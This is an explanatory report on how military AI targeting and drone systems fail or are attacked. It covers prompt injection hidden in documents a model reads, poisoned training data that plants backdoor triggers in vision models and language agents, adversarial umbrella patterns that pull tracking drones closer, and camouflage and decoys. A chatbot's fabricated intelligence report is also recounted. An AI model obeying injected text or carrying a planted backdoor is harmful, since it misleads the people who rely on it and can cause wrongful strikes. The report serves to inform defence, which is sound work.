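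In Baker's account, people failed to update the database, and others had built a system so fast that this failure killed people. However, an analyst did notice the change in 2019, according to later reporting in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database. Officials then reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Σγούρδου (2026), in a Greek summary of a CNN report, writes that military personnel ignored warnings about old data. The US government therefore had the correct information, but the people planning the strike were using a record that had not been corrected.

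Outdated imagery does not fully explain the mistake either. The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, the playground was probably already visible in it.

Several people should have had a chance to notice the error. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said that Central Command normally keeps a list of planned targets that military lawyers can scrutinise, and that reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official responsible for that work reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir told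 Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data, and later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

Reports differ on how much to blame AI. Baker objects to coverage that blamed a chatbot, since language models had nothing to do with the targeting. Semafor's sources blame people. Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's internal review list overreliance on AI as one of several causes. These positions are partly compatible, because people failed to correct the record and software helped them act on it with less time for checking.

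An intruder's false entry could have passed through the same process. Lawyers, reviewers and software would all have read the same classification, so their agreement would have added little evidence that it was true. Maven's new function might catch a forged entry that conflicts with other intelligence, but it would be much less likely to do so if the intruder had also deleted the conflicting report, or if that report was in a database that Maven couldn't read.

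A forged entry differs from the Minab record, which nobody had altered without authority. That record's integrity was intact in the strict sense, and even a perfect log of every edit would have shown nothing wrong. A forged entry leaves a trace if the army keeps good logs, but the forger can choose which building to target and on which day.

### Hiding instructions for a language model

Prompt injection means placing text where a language model will read it as an instruction. In a civilian example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer asks a model to summarise a job applicant's strengths and weaknesses, and the applicant's CV contains a sentence telling the model what to write. White letters on a white page would hide the sentence from a human reader. The paper calls this indirect injection because the applicant never talks to the model.

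The attack works because the employer's request and the CV reach the model together as text. A conventional program can keep commands and data separate, but a language model has to judge from meaning and context which words are commands, and has no reliable internal mechanism for telling the two apart, as *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) explains. Anybody who controls an outside source that the model reads can therefore try to give it orders. In the title of a post cited by *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that prompt injection "may be worse" than SQL injection, an older way of smuggling commands into databases.

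In the sawmill case, the enemy would need to get text into a web page, a captured document or an intercepted message that the army's model will read. The enemy might use that text to instruct the model to call the site a confirmed command post, or to leave out the families who have moved in. The model's summary could then be misleading even if the photograph, the phone records and the register were all accurate, and the officer may read only the summary. If the model can also search databases or send messages, the enemy may be able to make it do that too.

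Prompt injection is a well-established danger in civilian software. *Skill-Inject* (2026) notes that OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks it as the greatest threat to applications built on language models. It also notes that researchers have found working attacks on widely used products such as Microsoft Copilot. *CourtGuard* (2025) warns that vulnerable models increasingly have access to military intelligence. None of these papers reports an injection that affected a strike.

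Filters that look for injected instructions help, but they make mistakes. *CourtGuard* reports that a commercial filter scored about 92.5 per cent on a test made by its developer. Some of its errors would be false alarms, so the score doesn't show what share of attacks it misses. An enemy can also try many times. If a filter stops 95 per cent of attempts, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 50 attempts will get through.

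In 2026, a chatbot's false statement ended up in a US intelligence report and led to a near miss, although there is no evidence that anybody planted the statement. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN investigation, describes the report, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to Schuler's summary, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

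Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Three US senators soon demanded investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

An enemy using prompt injection would try to cause this kind of mistake on purpose. The Chinese ship report was in a familiar format, so readers had no obvious reason to doubt it. The officials caught the error by checking the original material. That check would also work against an injected instruction, as long as they did not ask the same model to read the material.

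### Which defences would help

Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and who has changed them. Hershkovitz wants governments to require this record as soon as they start building a dataset. Staff could then trace an item to its source and judge how much to trust it, though they would also need a plan for data that turn out to be unreliable.

The false ship tracks show how provenance can help expose false data. A receiver at Gdynia in Poland had apparently picked up a ship near Kiel in Germany, more than 300 miles away and far outside normal range. Anyone who knew which receiver had reported the position could have rejected it. But other false positions came from receivers close to the supposed ship and would have passed this test. Bergman wanted more information linking positions to antennas to trace the source of the false ones.

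An army can misinterpret a record even when its provenance is sound. After a SIM card is swapped, for example, the signal is still genuine, but the phone may belong to a different person. Many honest witnesses also post photographs without provenance information, so an army that rejects everything without it will lose true reports along with false ones.

Independent sensors come closer to testing the claim itself. Satellite images exposed all 15 of the false warship tracks that Bergman checked. But the radar satellite he used captured images of a given place in Europe only about every other day. One track put the destroyer USS Roosevelt inside Russian waters so briefly that there was no image to compare with it.

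Krohley recommends more reporting from people on the ground, in a consistent form that military software can use. This would help most where an army has few such people. The former drone operator thought mistakes were more likely in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan than in Afghanistan for this reason. Informants can also lie, so their reports need checking too.

An army can avoid the mistake in the three-report example by counting sources according to their origin, so that all reports that depend on one phone, photograph or witness would count as one source. Copies used to be easier to recognize because they often shared the same wording, but a language model can now rewrite one false report in a hundred different ways. Military summaries also lead to double counting. If a database stores both a post and an intelligence report based on it, a later search may return them as two separate sources.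 Each summary therefore has to list its original sources.

Access logs, which record who opened or changed each entry, mainly help against tampering inside a database. Staff can use them to spot an account that altered 40 coordinates at three in the morning, and to restore the old values. Logs help much less if the intruder uses the account of somebody who changes coordinates every day, or can edit the log too. Keeping a copy on a separate system helps against edits to the log. Requiring two people to approve a change to a target's position or protected status helps against misuse of a trusted account, though it will slow down honest corrections like the one needed for Minab.

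People can apply all these checks only if they have time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer might notice an injected instruction if the approval screen shows the original documents, but even a careful officer would miss it if the screen shows only the model's summary.

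A stricter safeguard would limit what an unverified post can trigger. A post might send a surveillance drone to look at the sawmill but could never put the sawmill on a strike list by itself. The same rule could stop a language model that has read outside text from editing target records. An enemy could still waste surveillance time. If each check takes two hours of drone flight, a hundred fake posts would use up 200 hours. The army would lower its risk of bombing the wrong building but run short of surveillance, which is usually a good trade but could be a bad one during an enemy attack.

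The rule should be looser for information that might stop a strike. The school in Minab had an official website, and Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of it. The public record was right about the building when the military database was wrong. An enemy could abuse a looser rule by inventing a school website to protect a barracks. So a website should not cancel a strike automatically, but it should pause the strike until somebody has examined a recent image of the building. A delay of a day or two will rarely matter much for a building that has been on a target list for years.

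## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

False posts and altered records mislead an army while it is choosing targets, but data poisoning starts earlier. An adversary plants corrupted material in the data that a model learns from or retrieves, perhaps years before anyone uses the model in a war. If an enemy had tampered with the images used to train the vision model in the sawmill strike, the drone could have picked the wrong vehicle even though every record about the sawmill was accurate.

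### How a few examples can change a model

A vision model contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program gives the model an image, compares the model's answer with a person's label for the image, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of these corrections, the model gets most images right. The program treats every label as correct, so a false label shifts the weights toward the wrong answer.

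Correctly labelled examples usually outweigh a few mislabelled ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images show tanks that somebody has labelled "tractor", while 2,000 show similar tanks with the right label. The correct labels outnumber the false ones twenty to one, so the false labels do little damage. But suppose each of the 100 mislabelled tanks has a yellow square on its turret, and no other image does. These images are still only 1 per cent of the data, but they are the only ones that teach the model about yellow squares. The model can match every label by classifying plain tanks as "tank" and tanks with a yellow square as "tractor". This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger.

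Other kinds of poisoning lower a model's overall accuracy. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a test with radar images of tanks and other military vehicles. The researchers altered the background of each training image in a way that depended on the type of vehicle, so the model learned to rely on the background. It correctly classified 99.9 per cent of test images when they had the same alterations, but only 82.2 per cent of unaltered ones. An army that tested this model on genuine images would probably notice the problem.

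An object detector is a model that finds and labels objects in an image. According to *ODPure* (2026), a backdoor can make the detector mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there. An enemy would want the detector to miss its tanks, but an attacker who can put a sticker on a bus might prefer to have the bus mislabeled.

### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

Researchers use three numbers to describe a backdoor. The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker corrupted. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wants.

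In this invented example, an army accepts a target recogniser if it gets at least 94 per cent of 2,000 test images right.

| | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 0% | 1% |
| Correct answers on 2,000 ordinary images (clean accuracy) | 1,900 (95.0%) | 1,896 (94.8%) |
| "Tractor" answers on 200 tanks with a yellow square (attack success rate) | 4 (2%) | 180 (90%) |

The army sees only the accuracy on clean images, and both models pass. It can't conclude anything from the difference of four images, because two equally good models would often differ by ten or more if each were tested on a different set of 2,000 images. A longer test wouldn't help either, unless it included tanks with yellow squares on them.

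A backdoored model can even score higher than a clean one in testing. Developers often split one collection of images into training and test sets. If 1 per cent of the collection is poisoned, 20 of the 2,000 test images show a tank with a yellow square and the label "tractor". The backdoored model would be marked correct on about 18 of them because it gives the same false label, and the clean model on almost none.

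### Getting poison into public data

An attacker first has to get the corrupted examples into somebody's training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this could be cheap. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. When a website's domain name expires, anybody can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. By the paper's calculation, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a popular dataset, or about 40,000 images.

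The researchers simulated the attack on their own copy of the public dataset by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. In 60 per cent of cases, the resulting model gave a chosen picture the false label they wanted. Making a model mislabel one known picture is much easier than making it mislabel every tank that drives past a camera.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia. Its editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many developers train models on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A false edit made just before a page is copied would stay in the copy after editors corrected the live page. The researchers searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had bought old websites to poison the data and found none.

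Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

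A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a poisoned document had about 1,680, so the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent.

If the trigger, like the yellow square, never appears in clean text, adding more clean text does not correct what the model has learned about the trigger. This may be why the extra clean text gave so little protection.

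Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a simple malfunction, because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with models of up to 4 billion weights. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the original training text, or about 500,000 documents, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

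The backdoor survived, and its effect was stronger in larger models. When the trigger was a kind of text that the victim's own files might contain, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1 per cent. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant, the largest model's rate was 10.5 per cent. A single run with 2,500 poisoned documents reached only 1.4 per cent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

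An attacker can plant a simple malfunction with 250 poisoned documents, but there is no evidence that this many can give reliable control over what an agent does. A backdoor that works in only about 8 per cent of single attempts could reach the 92.7 per cent success rate over 32 attempts. An 8 per cent rate would be enough against software that reads thousands of intelligence reports, but not against a drone that makes one attack.

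### Experiments with drones and military vehicles

*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes experiments that used poisoned images to plant backdoors in models for classifying satellite images by land use and road quality. Attackers have had less success with models that find vehicles in a scene, which is a harder task.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, gathered 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks for *AutoDetect* (2025). They added a small coloured patch to some training images and labelled every object in those images "military truck". The next table shows the most successful attack on one modern detector at each poison rate. The last column is an F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms.

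| Poison rate | Attack success rate | Score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.9% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

Once the attack succeeded about half the time, the detector performed so badly that an ordinary test would reveal the problem. An older detector did slightly worse, with an attack success rate of up to 52.2 per cent. The detectors also mistook other vehicles for military trucks in images without the patch, often as frequently as in images with it. Much of the attack's measured success may therefore have come from the thousands of normal-looking features that the false labels had corrupted, rather than from the patch. The researchers warn that their dataset is small, that it mostly shows vehicles from the ground and that they added the patches digitally.

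A drone's landing system was also hard to fool completely. Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, filmed landing pads from an aircraft and put a small chessboard pattern into 30 per cent of their training images. The model was right on 96.4 per cent of clean images and 73.3 per cent of those with the pattern, a serious drop for an aircraft that has to land.

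An attacker who also controls the training process can plant a much more reliable backdoor. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) poisoned half of the training images and changed how the training program corrected the model's errors. In digital tests with the trigger in a fixed position, the detectors missed 93 to 98 per cent of the traffic signs that carried it. With physical triggers on real signs, they missed 60 to 85 per cent. An earlier method that changes only the data caused detectors to miss between 0.5 and 70 per cent of the real signs, depending on the detector. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone are an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in an object detector.

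They made each digital trigger a tenth as wide as the object and left out any trigger smaller than four pixels, so the object had to be at least 40 pixels across. A distant lorry may take up far fewer pixels in a drone's camera image. *DETOUR* (2026) addresses such problems with printable triggers designed to work in different positions, at different sizes and from different viewing angles.

None of these teams had to get poisoned images into a closed military dataset, and none showed that a backdoor still works after an army has retrained the model on its own images and used it in smoke, rain and mud. An attacker would have to overcome both obstacles in the same weapon.

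### Poisoning as a strategy

Hershkovitz argues that governments should worry about their own routine work as much as about break-ins. Staff download public datasets, adapt models shared online, pay outsiders to label images and connect language models to document collections. Each step can bring in poisoned material without anyone breaking into a protected system. The material may then stay dormant until a crisis or a trigger activates it, so a state could prepare an attack in peacetime.

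Human review may also offer less protection than it seems to. Analysts and language models both rely on sources such as Wikipedia, so an analyst who checks a model's answer there may read the same page that misled the model.

The experiments support the argument about access, but the memorandum offers less evidence from real attacks. Two of its four "real-world" cases were research projects. One was the work by Carlini's team on LAION and Wikipedia, which poisoned no public data, and the other was a 2018 study of models that calculate doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

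A third case is Pravda, the Russian-linked network mentioned earlier, whose manipulated material has also reached several language editions of Wikipedia. AI developers may collect this material for training, and chatbots that search the web can repeat it even if they were not trained on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on manipulated material by adding slanted public comments to the data of small language models. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the smallest model's preference for the answer the comments favoured rose from 55 to 74 per cent. Later training on clean instructions removed more than half of this effect in the smallest model and over 85 per cent in the two largest.

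The agents' backdoors, by contrast, survived best in the larger models. This may be because ordinary instructions contain plenty of evidence against a general slant but never contain the trigger. If so, the Pravda network is a poor guide to how long a backdoor would last. Slanting a model's answers about politics is also very different from making a drone attack the wrong vehicle.

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States corrupt the data from which Chinese and Russian military systems learn, so that those systems misidentify American equipment in a war. The operations would be covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti thinks the surest method, though also the hardest and riskiest, is to recruit an engineer inside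 the enemy's programme. This fits the experiments, since such an engineer might control the training process as well as the data.

Conti writes that the law of war does not formally bind covert operations in peacetime, but recommends following its principles anyway. The principle of distinction would limit poisoning to military systems, but poison in a public dataset reaches everyone who downloads it, including companies that make driverless cars. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and a poisoned targeting system might send a missile to an apartment block. Conti proposes addressing these problems with triggers that work only in narrowly defined military situations.

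The TNO experiment suggests this may be difficult. Its poisoned detectors labeled other vehicles "military truck" even without a patch. The only other vehicles in the dataset were tanks and civilian cars, so an attack meant to protect American tanks could make an enemy's drones more dangerous to civilians.

Conti also acknowledges practical objections. An enemy might keep using a damaged system because it still destroys things, and might blame the United States for the civilians it kills. Other states could retaliate in kind, and the American military depends on open, commercial and foreign data too. Poisoning would make misidentification more likely but not certain, so American commanders would have trouble planning operations that rely on a backdoor, especially if they couldn't tell whether the enemy had since retrained its model.

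Conti sees a further benefit if an enemy loses trust in its AI and returns to slower human decisions. But the enemy would first have to suspect a problem, and a backdoor is most useful when it is unsuspected. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to cause doubt than as a way to protect a particular tank on a given day.

### Screening, audits and retraining

Developers can look for poison before training a model. To stop an attacker from swapping pictures on old websites, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each file with the list of addresses. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. Six of the datasets they studied have since added hashes. Hashes can't help if a picture was already poisoned when the list was made, and checking them also excludes harmless pictures that a website has resized.

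Screening programs examine the images themselves. Liezenga and colleagues built one called AutoDetect, which compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained on ordinary photographs, it reconstructs an unusual patch badly, and a large error in one spot makes the image suspect. Given one poisoned and one clean image from the military collection, it would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time. It barely detected the smallest patches, and it would probably miss an unaltered image with a false label.

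Poisoned text can be harder to find because it may look like ordinary text. In a test described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filters they tried found none, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) presents another kind of poisoning that can survive screening. For captioned images, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results against 19 attack variants. However, its filter also removes some clean data, and attackers who know how it works may be able to adapt.

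Model audits check for backdoors after training, which is useful for an army that buys a model and never sees the training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied these audits for several years in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably makes the model fail, and might reconstruct the yellow square. It was arguably the more successful method, but it needs a lot of computing power.

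Audits also find flaws that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut as it would a backdoor. An army should want to know about both kinds of flaw, but an audit's result won't show whether somebody has sabotaged the data. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), one existing audit method for object detectors fails if the backdoor is not tied to a particular pair of labels, and another works on only one family of detectors.

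Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible triggers to search. They also found no method guaranteed to remove a known backdoor without harming the model's normal abilities. They recommend several layers of defence and a dedicated team that attacks models before deployment, as DARPA's SABER programme is meant to do for battlefield systems.

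Robust training is meant to limit how much a few examples can change the result. Developers can, for example, split the data into 50 parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Ten poisoned images can then affect at most ten models, leaving 40 to outvote them. A hundred poisoned images would reach most of the models, but one or two images per model may be too few to plant a backdoor. However, each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so if there are just 30 pictures of a new enemy launcher, at least 20 of the models will have none to learn from.

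Retraining from scratch on trusted data is the most thorough remedy. A short extra round of training is much less reliable. Dunnett and colleagues gave their backdoored detectors another round with 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40 per cent of the signs with the trigger. Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoors from Hu's agents either. But few armies have enough images of their own to retrain from scratch. Liezenga and colleagues say that building a military detector without public datasets or ready-made models takes a very long time and is sometimes impossible.

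A smaller trusted collection is still useful for testing. Soldiers could photograph vehicles themselves and record who took and labelled each picture, so that the test images don't come from the same poisoned public collection as the training data. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, since nobody can guarantee clean data. A drone's software could require a second model to agree on the target. An attacker would then have to plant the same trigger in both models, which is much harder if they learned from different data, but not if both developers started from the same ready-made model.

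## Deceiving cameras and tracking software

Poisoning a model requires access to its training data, but an enemy without that access can still change what a drone's camera sees by painting a lorry, parking a dummy beside it or opening a patterned umbrella. The drone may then lose its target, attack the wrong object or come too close to the people it is watching.

### From picture to steering command

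A drone that uses a camera to follow or attack a target usually runs a detector, a tracker and a controller. The detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds and gives it a confidence score. The tracker follows one chosen object from frame to frame, and the controller turns that object's box into steering commands.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) describes a common kind of tracker. When somebody selects a target, the tracker stores a picture of it. In each new frame, it searches the area around the target's last position, proposes several boxes that might contain the same object and keeps the one with the highest confidence. It ignores the rest of the image, so it won't switch to a similar person on the far side of a field.

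The controller steers to keep the box in the middle of the image. Suppose the camera's focal length, a measure of its magnification, is 800 pixels. If the centre of the box is 80 pixels to the right of the middle, the target is about 5.7 degrees to the right (the angle whose tangent is 80 ÷ 800), and the drone turns that way. An attack drone can keep flying at the box. A drone that films or watches a person also has to keep its distance, which it can estimate with the same formula as Scaleout's drone: focal length × real height ÷ height in the image.

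A person 1.7 metres tall who fills 136 pixels is 800 × 1.7 ÷ 136 = 10 metres away. Many drones skip this calculation and fly forward when the box shrinks below its starting size and backward when it grows above it, which has the same effect.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Attackers often find one by reversing the training method, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting the image to increase the error. Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial example doesn't require tampering with the model.

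Tiny changes to an image can be enough because a model combines evidence from many pixels. In a very simplified model, the score for "lorry" is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a person would not notice if every pixel changed by one step. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the directions so that every change lowers the score, which then falls by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

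*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, an older report from Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the weakness to the way models learn. They train on a finite set of examples, so an attacker can invent endless variations that the set doesn't contain. The report warns that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light, and calls such tricks easy.

These attacks are harder outdoors than on a computer, where the attacker can set every pixel, because a printed pattern has to work through a camera the attacker doesn't control. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) lists changes of viewpoint and light, sensor noise, movement and cluttered backgrounds among the obstacles. Distance alone removes most of the fine detail. With the 800-pixel camera, a printed square one centimetre wide is only 0.8 pixels wide at 10 metres and blurs into its neighbours. At 100 metres,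 an umbrella one metre across is only eight pixels wide.

Researchers therefore simulate many random angles, colours and levels of brightness while designing a pattern, and look for one that works well on average. This makes the pattern more reliable, but only against the kinds of variation they simulated.

### The FlyTrap umbrella

Xie's team, at the University of California, Irvine, used printed umbrellas to make drones fly towards the person they were following. Earlier attacks on trackers mostly made them lose the target, which an operator can fix by selecting the target again. A drone that comes close enough can be caught in a net or crash.

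The person opens the umbrella and points it at the drone. The pattern makes the tracker shrink its box from the whole person to a small part of the umbrella, while reporting high confidence. In the example above, a box that shrinks to half the person's actual height is 68 pixels tall, so the drone calculates a distance of 800 × 1.7 ÷ 68 = 20 metres. If it is set to keep 10 metres away, it flies forward until the box is 136 pixels tall again. By then the person's actual height in the image is 272 pixels, so the drone settles at 800 × 1.7 ÷ 272 = 5 metres.

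A box that always covers half the person's height can only halve the distance. To bring the drone from 10 metres to half a metre, the box has to shrink to a twentieth of the person's height. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a progressive pattern, with smaller shapes nested inside larger ones. As the drone approaches and its camera resolves more detail, the tracker locks on to an ever smaller part of the pattern. If the box covers only a quarter of the person's height by the time the drone reaches 5 metres, the drone again calculates 20 metres and keeps approaching.

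The researchers tested four published trackers whose workings they knew: MixFormer and three versions of an older design, SiamRPN. They also tested three consumer drones whose software they had not seen. These were closed-loop tests, in which each movement of the drone changes the next image. The table shows how often the drone ended up close enough for a net gun (9 metres), a projector attack on its cameras (6 metres) or a hit with the umbrella (0.5 metres).

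| Tracker or drone | Pattern | 9 m | 6 m | 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer | Progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet) | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN (ResNet) | Progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN (AlexNet) | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN (MobileNet) | Ordinary | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Ordinary | 60% | 30% | 0% |
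| DJI Neo | Ordinary | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | Ordinary | – | – | 80% |

The test conditions make the perfect scores for the published trackers less impressive. For safety, the drone never took off, and someone carried it forward by hand until the box was back to its original size. The team used seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, so some runs began within range of the net gun. The tests also used the same person and place as the videos used to design the patterns. The last column is the most informative, because no run started near half a metre and only the progressive patterns brought the drone that close.

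The tests on consumer drones were real flights. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away, and in one recorded flight it descended at 2.5 metres per second while moving forward at 5. The team also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net. The two smaller drones normally follow from about 2 metres, so only the crash test applied to them. Xie and colleagues suspect that these models lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has. Each drone made ten flights, which is too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent.

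The pattern itself seems to have caused the effect, rather than the presence of a large object hiding the person. When Xie and colleagues repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella, none of the drones reacted. Patterns with similar colours but designed against other trackers also failed.

But only one of the umbrellas worked on the consumer drones, the one with the ordinary MixFormer pattern, which looks a little like a standing person. Ordinary patterns also transferred better to unfamiliar software in digital tests on video. The researchers scored each pattern by how often it shrank the box with enough confidence, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Progressive patterns, which could pull a drone all the way in, scored 53.6 per cent on average against the tracker they were designed for but only 4.0 per cent against the others. Ordinary patterns scored 13.1 per cent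 against other trackers, and the one for MixFormer scored 18.2.

Changing the person and place mattered less. The progressive patterns still scored 34.0 per cent against the trackers they were made for when neither the person nor the place had appeared in the design videos. A printed photograph of a different person in a different place scored 12.6 per cent.

### Tyres, paint and dummies

Armies were deceiving human observers long before they had to deceive software. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies placed inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts took them for an invasion force. The Belfer Center compares those analysts to a vision model, since both matched shapes and markings to patterns they had learned. But the inflatable tanks had to look real to a person, whereas a model may be fooled by something a person would ignore.

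In 2023, Russian crews laid tyres on the wings of bombers at the Engels air base. Ukraine had recently received missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images during the final approach. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her statement as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse such missiles. Her statement is good evidence that the trick works on some models, but she gave no failure rate and named no missile that had missed a bomber.

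The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that the tyres might also have changed how the aircraft looked to a heat-sensing camera. The same outlet's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reports that Russia's Black Sea Fleet had already covered large parts of some ships with infrared-suppressing paint. Elsewhere the Russians painted outlines of aircraft on the tarmac, probably to lure missiles on to bare concrete.

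By June 2026 Russian forces in occupied Ukraine had painted zebra stripes or swirling white leaves over the dark green of their lorries. Ukraine was using drones to hunt vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that civilians also use. One type, the American-made Hornet, reportedly costs $6,000 and lets an operator choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and leave the final attack to the drone. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint makes lorries look unlike anything in the images used to train the software. Ukraine could retrain it on thousands of pictures of striped lorries, but the Russians could then change the pattern.

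Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that a military model should not generalise too freely, because one trained to find military buses could start identifying school buses as well. But limiting generalisation also makes it easier to disguise a real military vehicle with unfamiliar paint, such as stripes. An army that makes its model generalise more to counter this disguise may therefore put civilian vehicles at greater risk.

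Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, writes that their effectiveness "remains to be seen" and that they make a lorry more conspicuous to people. Ukraine could also train its drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the road has them. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation agency, told RFE/RL that Ukraine keeps adapting to new camouflage but gave no details. The Russians keep trying new patterns, which suggests they think the paint helps, though it is so cheap that even a small chance of success might justify it.

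Decoys give the software a false target instead of hiding a real one. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russian forces were placing mannequins at fake air-defence positions along roads in occupied territory. The Ukrainian news agency UNN says they are meant to distract drones that use machine vision. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December, describes dummy launchers left in plain view near real ones that were much better concealed. A drone that ranks objects by how clearly it sees them could easily select the dummy.

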